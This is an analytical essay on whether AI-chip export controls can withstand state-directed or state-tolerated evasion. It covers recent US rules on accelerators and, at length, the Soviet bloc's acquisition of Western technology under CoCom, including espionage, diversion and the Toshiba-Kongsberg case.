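# How Effective Are Chip Export Controls Against Determined State-Level Evasion?

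## What do chip export controls try to deny, and what would success mean?

Chip export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain advanced semiconductors to particular countries or require a licence for it. The United States has applied such rules to the chips used for modern artificial intelligence since October 2022, chiefly to keep them from China, though Russia, Iran and North Korea face restrictions too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

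### Accelerators, training and weights

The controlled goods are accelerators, chips built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. Epoch AI puts the H100's release price at $34,000 and a typical accelerator's power draw at about 1,000 watts. It estimates that a frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

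Developers need so many chips because training a large AI model takes an enormous number of operations. A model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To set the weights, the developer repeatedly runs the model on vast quantities of data, measures its errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule, since rescinded, that would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In theory, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format that large developers now commonly use. One H100 would therefore take 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or nearly 1,600 years, to reach that threshold. Twenty thousand would take about a month,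 and somewhat longer in practice because chips working together spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. A single answer takes very little computation, but millions of users, or automated agents that work for hours, create a large and continuing demand. Inference also depends more than training does on how fast a chip can read its memory, and less on raw arithmetic speed. Developers need compute for research experiments as well, so a shortage can hold back several activities at once. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable software can run the model on far less hardware than its training took, so chip controls and weight security are part of the same problem.

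Accelerators differ so much in speed that the standard unit for counting them is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* computes it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk uses the same method in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, where 197,789 units of the A100, Nvidia's 2020 model, come to 62,363 H100e, or about 0.32 each. The much newer B200 counts for about 2.5. A thousand smuggled B200s therefore provide about 2,500 H100e, roughly eight times the 315 or so provided by a thousand smuggled A100s.

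H100e is a fair measure of capacity for training but a rougher one for everything else. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, scores only 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving inference because it has so much memory bandwidth.

### The American rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began the current controls on chip exports to China. BIS justified the rule on the grounds that China used advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and monitor its own citizens. The rule required a licence to export the most powerful accelerators to China, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice comes close to a ban. It also restricted the machines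 and expert help China would need to make such chips itself.

The first version of the controls, issued in October 2022, restricted a chip only if both its arithmetic speed and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, were high. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. It cut their interconnect bandwidth to 400 gigabytes a second (the A100 had 600) but left their arithmetic speed roughly unchanged, and Chinese firms bought them legally for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole that October. According to the National Law Review's summary, the revision removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. The bureau now looked at a chip's total processing performance (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits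 in each operand) and at how densely the chip packs that performance. The chip shortage therefore began about a year later than October 2022.

Nvidia responded next with the H20, which had limited computing power but high memory bandwidth. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (NVIDIA, 2025). Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the requirement had no end date and also covered AMD's comparable MI308. The concern was that the H20's fast connections made it suitable for supercomputers. By August, BIS had approved both chips for sale again, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

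In December 2025 President Trump went a good deal further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has more than six times the speed of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out on 15 January. For chips of the H200's class, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions:

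- total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second;
- shipments to China of no more than half the volume of the same product shipped to customers in the United States;
- testing by an independent laboratory on American soil;
- screening by the Chinese buyer of anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. The government's share, now 25%, is an import tariff due when the chips enter the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) treats the legality of this arrangement as an open question.

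Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that, six weeks after the rule allowing sales took effect, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. The newsletter AI Central attributes the lack of sales largely to Beijing, which had instructed customs officers to block the chip and steered demand towards domestic suppliers.

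### Four tests of success

A state can get at computing power in four ways, and the sum of them is the quantity that matters:

available compute = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + remote access

Legal imports include chips that buyers stockpiled before a rule took effect. Remote access means renting or owning accelerators in a foreign data centre and using them over a network. It belongs in the sum because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, a machine's location does not determine who uses it. US law still generally permitted Chinese customers to do this in April 2026, before the November rule on remote access.

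Whether an export control "works" depends on the standard used to judge it. The strictest standard is complete denial, meaning that no controlled accelerator reaches the target. A second is that the target ends up with a smaller total stock than it would otherwise have had. A third is that the target reaches a given level of compute later. The last is that each unit takes more money and effort to obtain.

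American officials have mostly described aims that fit the weaker tests. BIS wrote in 2022 of limiting China's ability to obtain chips, and the Congressional Research Service describes the purpose as "slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, spoke of imposing costs. The same facts can count as success or failure depending on the test, as Lind and Mastanduno show in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison with CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. They argue that CoCom plainly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military peer, but that the answer is much less clear if it was meant to preserve a Western lead in military technology.

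A hypothetical case shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose a state's stock of compute would double every year without controls and reach one million H100e at the end of year three. With controls, it has 500,000 H100e by then.

| Source of compute, end of year three (H100e) | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 900,000 | 0 |
| Domestic production | 100,000 | 250,000 |
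| Smuggled chips | 0 | 150,000 |
| Remote access | 0 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

Suppose also that a smuggled H100 costs $50,000, while a legal one would have cost $30,000. The control has failed badly at complete denial, because 150,000 H100e of forbidden hardware got through. A newspaper could accurately report smuggling on an enormous scale, but the control still passes the other three tests. The state's stock is half what it would have been. Without the control, the state would have had 500,000 H100e at the end of year two, so it is a year late. It also pays two-thirds more for each smuggled chip.

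The stock test and the delay test are linked by the rate of growth. If compute doubles every *T* months with or without controls, and the controls leave the state with a fraction *f* of what it would have had, the delay is *T* × log₂(1/*f*). New AI computing capacity worldwide has lately been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a state's stock grew at that pace, halving it would buy nine months, and even cutting it by 90% would buy only about two and a half years. Fast growth makes a large shortfall worth surprisingly little time. (A control that also lowers the target's growth rate does better than this, because the gap then widens every year.)

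The cost test is probably the weakest of the four against a government. A state that regards AI as a matter of national security may pay a price two-thirds higher, even if the same increase might lead a company to drop a project.

### The missing comparison

Effectiveness is the difference between what the state would have had without controls and what it has with them. Nobody observes the first amount, which is in the left-hand column of numbers in the table. In an invented case we can choose it, but for China we have to estimate it, and several things make that difficult.

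Part of China's domestic production would exist anyway, because Beijing set out in 2014 to build a complete semiconductor industry by 2030. The controls may have enlarged that industry by keeping Nvidia out of the Chinese market, or shrunk it by withholding manufacturing equipment, and quite possibly did both. Chinese firms might not have been able to buy every chip they wanted even without the controls, since Epoch AI notes that most leading AI companies elsewhere cannot get enough either. China's shortage of H200s in early 2026 cannot be credited entirely to American policy, because Washington had just offered to relieve it. Similarly, Lind and Mastanduno think that Cold War export controls likely mattered, but they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the controls from that of the Soviet economy's own inefficiency.

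The amount of smuggling can't substitute for the missing comparison. In the hypothetical case, smuggling replaced a sixth of the lost legal imports, while domestic production and remote access together replaced more than that. A study of smuggling alone would have missed most of what replaced those imports.

### Who does the evading

China gets some computing power lawfully despite the controls. Nvidia broke no rule when it designed the H800, and Chinese companies that rented foreign accelerators in 2025 generally broke none either. Evasion means getting controlled goods by breaking the rules, and the target government's role in it matters a great deal.

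A state directs evasion when its own agencies order the goods, pay for them and organise the route. The Soviet Union is the model, having responded to CoCom's export controls with smuggling, espionage and shipment through third countries. A state tolerates evasion when private traders do the work and the government could interfere but doesn't. Evasion is purely private when a broker diverts chips for profit and the receiving government neither asked for them nor would protect the trade.

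On present evidence, chip smuggling into China looks mostly like tolerated evasion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found that all the known diversion cases ran through middlemen, and the motive appears to be money. But China has not outlawed the sale of export-controlled chips within its borders, where a sizeable grey market has grown up, so it is making little effort to prevent resale. Beijing's blocking of the H200, and its earlier restrictions on the H20, suggest that it can act against foreign chips when it wants to. That inference has limits, since stopping declared cargo at customs is much easier than finding mislabelled servers.

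"Determined state-level evasion" covers both evasion that the target state directs and evasion that it tolerates, because in either case the controlling country's enforcement stops at the target's border. American prosecutors can charge a broker in California or press for an arrest in Singapore, but they cannot count on Chinese police to raid a reseller in Shenzhen. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting even the licensed end users in China. A purely private smuggler risks prosecution at both ends of the route and gives up when the risk outweighs the profit. If the target state protects the market, a smuggler can lose a shipment or a partner and start again with a new front company.

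## How did the Soviet bloc obtain Western technology despite CoCom?

The United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It was founded in 1949 and began work in January 1950. By the early 1980s its fifteen members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and Spain (Spain joined CoCom in 1985). Delegates met in Paris and maintained three lists, which covered munitions, nuclear goods, and "dual-use" industrial goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Computers and chipmaking machines mostly fell under the industrial list, and most disputes among members were about that list.

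CoCom's members had agreed informally, without a treaty, to apply the same export control lists. Each government wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licences and ran its own customs checks. Decisions had to be unanimous, so Washington could veto a French or Japanese sale, but any reluctant ally could also keep a new item off the list. CoCom could not punish a member for lax enforcement, and customs work varied a good deal between members, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 study by an American expert panel.

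A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, and the sale went ahead if no other member objected. During détente in the 1970s, these requests grew to more than a thousand a year. The committee approved nearly all of them, and the United States was among the most frequent applicants. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States stopped agreeing to exceptions for the Soviet Union.

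Much useful technology thus went east legally. The CIA's declassified 1982 report *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* describes open purchases of several thousand minicomputers and of American grinding machines that made precision bearings for missiles. The largest computers remained off limits. Gus Weiss, an economist on the National Security Council staff, led a review of computer exports for President Nixon. In 1974 Nixon moderately raised the limit on the power of exported computers but kept the ban on machines suited to nuclear weapons design and codebreaking (Weiss, *Duping the Soviets*).

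### From a ministry's request to the factory

The Soviet state ran a procurement programme, with budgets, priority codes and annual reports, to obtain what it couldn't buy openly. The fullest public description is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper that drew on the programme's own records. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), a small committee of the ministers in charge of weapons production, was at the centre of the programme.

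In the early 1980s, for example, the Ministry of the Electronics Industry requested a memory-chip tester made by the American firm Fairchild. The VPK gave the request a code for items that would substantially cut the time and cost of producing a new weapon. It set a spending limit of 4.5 million roubles and assigned the job jointly to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB, the civilian intelligence service. They got the tester, and Soviet engineers copied its design. According to the white paper, this saved several hundred man-years of work.

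The VPK issued between 3,000 and 5,000 new, amended or renewed requests of this kind a year, on behalf of twelve industrial ministries. Many named the Western firm that had the item, and some named the person. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases, a sum the Office of the Secretary of Defense valued at roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

Two intelligence services did most of the collecting. The KGB's Directorate T, which Soviet leaders set up in 1970 to gather science and technology, had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad in units called Line X, mostly trained scientists posing as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU, the military intelligence service, had some 1,500 officers abroad, whose duties all included collecting technical material. It probably did better than the KGB at meeting requests from several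 defence industries. For the ministry that made military communications equipment, it may have met ten times as many requests as the KGB.

Both services passed some of their tasks to East European allies, who attracted less suspicion. In one of the best-documented cases, William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defence firm, was short of money and had become friendly with a neighbour who turned out to be a Polish intelligence officer. The officer was working as vice-president of a Polish-owned company in Illinois. Over three years Bell sold him more than twenty highly classified reports for $110,000, according to the CIA's public report of April 1982, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

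Organizations outside the intelligence services also collected Western technology. The Academy of Sciences, the State Committee for Science and Technology and a committee for foreign economic relations used exchange visits, conferences and published papers. Their work often overlapped with spying, however. Weiss describes an agricultural delegation of 100 in which about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

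The acquired hardware and documents went to the State Committee for Science and Technology, which processed them centrally and checked whether the defence ministries used them. The ministries used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents. Sometimes they copied an item. The Soviet KR580IK80A microprocessor, for example, was a modified Intel 8080A, and its part number included Intel's. More often, a Western document let a design team skip a stage of research or abandon a bad approach. The ministries estimated how much they had saved, and the VPK sent a yearly summary to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

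The VPK mostly wanted single samples. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services jointly ran a separate programme to buy production equipment in quantity, which more closely resembled today's chip smuggling. In one year in the early 1970s, the programme illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces, 10 mask aligners (which position the circuit pattern over the silicon) and three circuit testers. The ministry's office for the illegal trade, staffed largely by intelligence officers, grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983.

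### The Farewell documents

Western governments knew little of this until 1981. That year Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the material Directorate T collected, began working for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him at the Ottawa summit that July, and the French shared the material with the CIA.

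Weiss, who read the documents, writes that they held the names of more than 200 Line X officers and more than 100 leads to the people those officers had recruited. They also summarised what the programme had sought and obtained, and what it still lacked. Twenty-five countries then expelled 141 Soviet officials in 1983, and Weiss says Line X's work in Europe collapsed. By then, Vetrov had stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. The investigation exposed his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him.

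The papers are fairly trustworthy on how the system was organised, because Soviet officials wrote them for one another and Western services could check the names of officers against people they were already watching. Mitterrand later suspected that Vetrov had been a CIA plant and dismissed the head of the French service over it, but Weiss calls that a mistake.

Their statistics need more caution. The VPK and its collectors were reporting their own success to the people who funded them, and the National Academies panel warned that they might have inflated it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings, yet thought these particular figures conservative because they left out capital costs. Both could be true. The totals themselves are not especially flattering to the programme. Reported savings on research came to 1.4 billion roubles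 for 1976–80, while half a billion roubles a year over the same period makes 2.5 billion set aside for purchases. (The comparison is rough, since the VPK may not have spent the whole fund and the savings cover only some of the acquisitions.)

Weiss says that in January 1982 he proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States use the Soviet shopping list to supply goods that would work at first and fail later. By his account, the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI did this, and doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. He says the Soviets never found out.

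Thomas Reed, another former National Security Council official, went further in a 2004 memoir, claiming that sabotaged software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. A retired KGB officer from the region denied it, and no contemporary record of such an explosion has surfaced. Weiss claimed less and was in a position to know, but he had also devised the plan, and an operation that its target never detected leaves little for anyone else to check. Some deception probably took place, but its effects are unproven.

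### Who counted, and what they counted

The white paper appeared in September 1985 under the name of Caspar Weinberger's Defense Department, which was pressing for tighter export controls. The CIA very likely wrote it. Robert Gates, who then ran the CIA's analytical side, sent copies to sympathetic outsiders, including an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation (Gates, 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). He noted in the letter that the organisation that wrote the paper was not named, but that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

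| Figure | Who counted | Who published it | Interest in a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a third of requests met, wholly or partly, each year | VPK | Office of the Secretary of Defense | The VPK answered to party leaders for results |
| Half of all requests fully met in 1976–80 (more than 3,500) | VPK | National Academies | Same Soviet incentive; the panel itself favoured shorter control lists |
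| Two-thirds to three-quarters of requests met | Directorate T's reports, as Weiss read them | Weiss | Line X was grading itself; Weiss had long warned of the threat |
| 60–70% of the requests met were the work of intelligence services | VPK | Office of the Secretary of Defense | The KGB and GRU competed for credit |
| About 90% of the most significant acquisitions involved intelligence services | VPK | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Same |
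| More than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, early 1970s to early 1980s | US and allied intelligence | Office of the Secretary of Defense | The department wanted tighter controls |

The three success rates in the table differ but may be compatible, because requests that the collectors failed to meet stayed on the list. If each request had a one-in-three chance every year, 56% would succeed within two years and 70% within three, so an annual rate of a third fits a cumulative rate of half or more. The rates also count every request equally, though one might be for a set of manuals and another for a factory's worth of machines. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that the programme collected each year were unclassified.

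The 2,500 pieces include both controlled equipment and equipment that anyone could sell to the Soviets, so the figure is not a count of contraband. The CIA claimed in 1982 that the acquired equipment and know-how could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics "if combined", but that condition was hard to meet with machines scattered across many plants.

The white paper divides acquisitions by the agency that made them and doesn't separate espionage, illegal trade and legal purchase. The agency alone doesn't indicate the method, because an intelligence officer can legally buy a technical journal. The closest substitute is the paper's estimate that about 70% of the most significant acquisitions were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise controlled by Western governments, which implies that about 30% were open to any buyer.

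The CIA's own 1982 statements show the same inconsistency between how the technology was acquired and who acquired it. The secret February version attributed the "overwhelming share" of militarily significant technology to clandestine acquisition and illegal trade. The public version two months later attributed the "overwhelming majority" to the Soviet and East European intelligence services. Neither gives a percentage. The CIA's deputy director, Bobby Inman, told the Senate that May that the services accounted for about 70%, though the agency is sometimes credited with a figure of about three-quarters. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) records him saying that the services had used "clandestine, technical, and overt collection operations". A newspaper account of his House testimony, *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*, attributes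 the same 70% to Soviet "espionage activities", a narrower category.

The National Academies panel concluded in 1987 that espionage was the most damaging channel, and that export controls do almost nothing to stop it because spies don't apply for export licences. A high estimate of how much technology was obtained by spying is therefore a poor argument for controlling more computers. The panel asked the intelligence agencies to distinguish between espionage, diversion and open purchase in future. It was also unconvinced by a separate Defense Department study that had tried to estimate the monetary value of the losses.

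### Through neutral and other third countries

CoCom existed to stop diversion, the illegal shipment of unclassified goods to a forbidden user, but goods could be diverted through countries outside the committee. These included the industrial countries Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, as well as Singapore, India and Brazil, which were also trading in advanced electronics by the 1980s. The panel found that many such countries either did not recognise restrictions on re-exporting CoCom goods or did not enforce them. A Soviet buyer could sometimes purchase a controlled item there without breaking any local law.

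Where the law did apply, traders found ways around it. A front company in a permitted country would order the equipment, name itself as the final user and sell it on, often several times. Goods in transit usually sat in customs-free zones, where officials were reluctant to open sealed shipments without strong evidence. Customs services had few inspectors for the volume of trade, and spotting a mislabelled machine took technical skill. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part in diversions, and assumed there were many more. Most routes ran through Europe, though traders were increasingly using Asia.

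Freelance traders did much of the work of obtaining the technology. They signed contracts in Moscow, out of reach of Western police, and took payment by letter of credit. They arranged the front companies, shipping and storage, and some also installed and serviced the machines. The Soviet side ran almost no legal risk. If a trader was caught, the Soviets lost a shipment and hired someone else.

Richard Mueller, a West German, was the best known of them. He had worked for Soviet buyers since the early 1970s and at one point controlled more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In his most famous attempt, in late 1983, his front firms in South Africa and West Germany bought seven VAX computers in the United States and sent them on towards the Soviet Union.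 The Soviets valued these machines, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but the National Academies panel reported that some of it arrived. In 1987 Mueller was still wanted in both West Germany and the United States.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious diversion began inside two CoCom members rather than going through a neutral country. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell a Soviet trade organisation four enormous milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes, which let them shape the blades of large ship propellers very precisely. More precise propellers make less noise under water, and the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines by their noise.

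CoCom's rules forbade the sale of machine tools that worked along more than two axes at once. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, and the ministry approved the export. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computerised controllers and misdescribed them in its export papers. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983, and Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four smaller five-axis machines.

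Toshiba Machine seems to have made the sale for commercial reasons. The order was large and the Soviets paid well. The company's managers also believed that a French competitor, Forest-Liné, had already sold the Soviets similar machines and would take the business if they refused. They may well have been right about the competition, because Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had supplied controllers for illegal sales by firms in several other CoCom countries. The legal risk was also small. When a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine in 1988, it fined the company two million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two of its executives suspended sentences.

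Kazuo Kumagai, a former Moscow representative of the small Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the sale, exposed it in a letter to CoCom in December 1985. Neither customs officers nor intelligence services had uncovered it. The Japanese trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denials and dropped the matter. The Japanese police made no arrests until 1987, after American pressure and a Norwegian investigation.

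The reaction was much angrier in Washington than in Tokyo. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban the two companies' products, and Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned the next day. Several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The sanctions that became law, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, were milder. For three years, they barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, and federal purchases from the two parent companies. American manufacturers that depended on Toshiba's parts had lobbied hard against broader sanctions, and Congress exempted spare parts, existing contracts and defence needs. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised the maximum penalties for illegal exports.

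How much the machines helped Soviet submarines is still uncertain. Members of Congress who wanted sanctions said restoring the American advantage would cost tens of billions of dollars, but quieter Soviet submarines had begun to appear before the milling machines could have made a difference. The Soviets had also learned from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, how easily the navy could track their submarines. He sold them secrets, which export controls could not have prevented, from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985.

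## Did the leaks close the Soviet gap in computing?

American officials and analysts estimated that the Soviet Union was anywhere from two to more than ten years behind in electronics and computing. Some disagreed with each other, but they were also measuring different things, such as when a first model appeared, how good an industry was, or how much computing a country could do.

The best-known estimate comes from the 1985 white paper on Soviet procurement. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the West's overall lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years, largely because of the Western equipment the Soviets had acquired. The white paper does not show where either number came from, and the department that published it wanted tighter controls.

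According to Lind and Mastanduno, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and his estimate doesn't show how much of the lead would have existed without the controls. The white paper's figure for a few years earlier was 10–12 years, which is hard to reconcile with Mountain's range unless the two estimates measured different things.

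The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", has the clearest method. It compares when American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered civilian products that did the same job.

| Estimate | What it measured | American or Western lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Lead in electronics to which controls contributed | 2–5 years |
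| Office of the Secretary of Defense, for the mid-1970s | Overall lead in microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, for 1985 | Overall lead in microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors, by first delivery | 4–6 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Memory chips, by first delivery | 3–5 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Magnetic disks, by first delivery | About 10 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Supercomputers, by first delivery | At least 9 years |

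The public white paper and the secret assessment, both very likely written by the CIA, agree quite closely on how far behind the Soviets were in chips by 1985. They differ more on whether the gap had been closing. The first microprocessor, Intel's 4004, came out in 1971, and the earliest Soviet one on the CIA's list dates from 1976. That is a lag of five years, at a time when the white paper puts the Soviets 10–12 years behind. In 1985 the CIA estimated the microprocessor lag at four to six years, so by this measure it had hardly changed. The white paper might still be right that the gap narrowed for the industry as a whole, because a country can make a few samples of a chip long before its factories can produce it reliably.

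Comparing the dates of first deliveries understates the gap because it leaves out production volume and quality. The CIA thought that including them would add at least several more years to the American lead. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency's analysts suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000 chips.

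### A tenth of the computers, a hundredth of the science

A lag in years doesn't measure how much computing a country can do. The CIA addressed this question in *Total Soviet Computing Power*, a twelve-page memorandum listed under September 1986 in *The Princeton Collection* (2001), a CIA index of declassified reports. The memorandum reportedly put Soviet capacity at about 10% of American capacity in general-purpose computing and about 1% in scientific computing, the heavy numerical work needed for things like weapons design.

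A country with 10% of another's computing capacity is 3.3 doublings behind, and one with 1% is 6.6 doublings behind. If American capacity doubled every two years (a round number, for illustration), the Soviet Union would have been nearly seven years behind in general computing and about 13 in scientific computing. Both gaps are longer than the four to six years by which Soviet microprocessors trailed.

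The 1% figure also explains why a single smuggled supercomputer could matter so much. Suppose the United States had 10,000 units of scientific computing capacity and the Soviet Union had 100. Smuggling in one large Western machine with 10 units of capacity would raise the Soviet total by 10%, although the same machine would add only 0.1% to the American total. Ten such machines would double Soviet capacity but still leave it at 2% of the American level. An official worried about one weapons laboratory could therefore reasonably consider a diversion serious, while an official worried about the overall balance could reasonably consider it minor.

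The same arithmetic applies to accelerators. A shipment of 1,000 H100e would be a 20% gain for a state that had 5,000 and a 0.1% gain for one that had a million. Small leaks therefore add proportionally far more to a poorly supplied state's stock than to China's.

The Soviet state could partly protect its most important programmes from the computer shortage by prioritising them. The CIA believed that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed few machines. However, the lack of supercomputers and fast disks still limited work that needed very high speeds, such as ballistic missile defence. Other users, including the Soviet Union's allies, went short, and the analysts expected this to hold back industry and economic growth.

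### Why copying kept the Soviet Union behind

The Soviets could obtain a Western chip fairly easily, but they then had to work out its design, adapt it to their own factories and get it into production. The copies in the CIA's comparison came out roughly four to seven years after the American originals.

In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller argues that this strategy "condemned them to backwardness". If copying a chip takes five years, Western firms are five years ahead by the time the copy is ready. If Soviet engineers then start on the newest Western chip, they finish five years behind again. The gap closes only if each copy takes less time than the one before. The white paper predicted that copying would get slower, since engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections in each chip and master more complicated manufacturing steps.

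Holding the gap steady was still an achievement, because chips were improving so fast. Soviet users had adequate supplies of 16-kilobit memory chips by 1980, and 64-kilobit samples probably existed soon afterwards. By late 1984, however, American and Japanese factories were making 256-kilobit chips. The CIA concluded that the Soviets had made progress but had been outpaced by faster progress elsewhere. The leaks may well have stopped the gap from growing, which would have helped the Soviets and harmed the West, but there is little sign that they closed it.

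Soviet factories were often the bottleneck. Most of the microprocessors that the CIA identified used a "bit-slice" design, in which several simple chips together do the work of one complicated chip. The CIA attributed this to Soviet plants' trouble making complicated chips. In some of the same chip technologies, Western and Japanese firms never used bit-slice designs, because they were inefficient. Soviet plants also made too few chips to learn as quickly as American manufacturers, who credited much of their improvement to large production runs that quickly exposed the steps that were ruining chips.

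A memory factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, shows how little good equipment could achieve by itself. The Soviets bought it complete from a Japanese firm, with enough documentation to build duplicates. The firm handed over the plant in December 1976, the year it stopped making that type of memory. The plant could in principle produce 120 million bits of memory a year. It produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

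The economist Philip Hanson found much the same dependence in the Soviet chemical industry, which imported Western plants. According to Lind and Mastanduno, who draw on his work, Soviet managers made British equipment exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". The managers were cautious because they had production quotas to meet and installing new machinery interrupted production. Success also brought them little reward, whereas a Western firm that took a risk on a new process could make a large profit.

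Soviet secrecy and central planning separated people who needed to work together. Military engineers had the best equipment and staff and could innovate reasonably well, but their work seldom reached civilian factories. Civilian industry had little to offer them. In the West, consumers bought enormous numbers of chips, and weapons makers could draw on what the industry learned. The CIA also thought Soviet officials restricted computers because people might use them against the regime. Another CIA report described a national computer literacy programme whose main part would not begin until 1991.

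These problems lasted a long time. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) called the industry "troubled and lagging". In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev was urging scientists and factories to supply more microelectronics and computers, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987). He also made supercomputers a top priority in April 1987, according to *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*.

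### The absorption argument

Lind and Mastanduno base their main comparison with China on this history. They argue that the Soviet Union's main problem was absorbing technology, meaning using, spreading and improving it, rather than getting it, since the country obtained much of what it wanted and still fell behind. China absorbs technology far better, so a leak of the same size should help it more.

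Yerevan and the chemical plants are probably the best evidence for the Soviet half of this argument. The Soviets bought whole Western or Japanese facilities under contract, with instructions and help from the seller, but the results were still disappointing. If the Soviets absorbed technology poorly even when they had good access to it, CoCom can't fully explain the lag.

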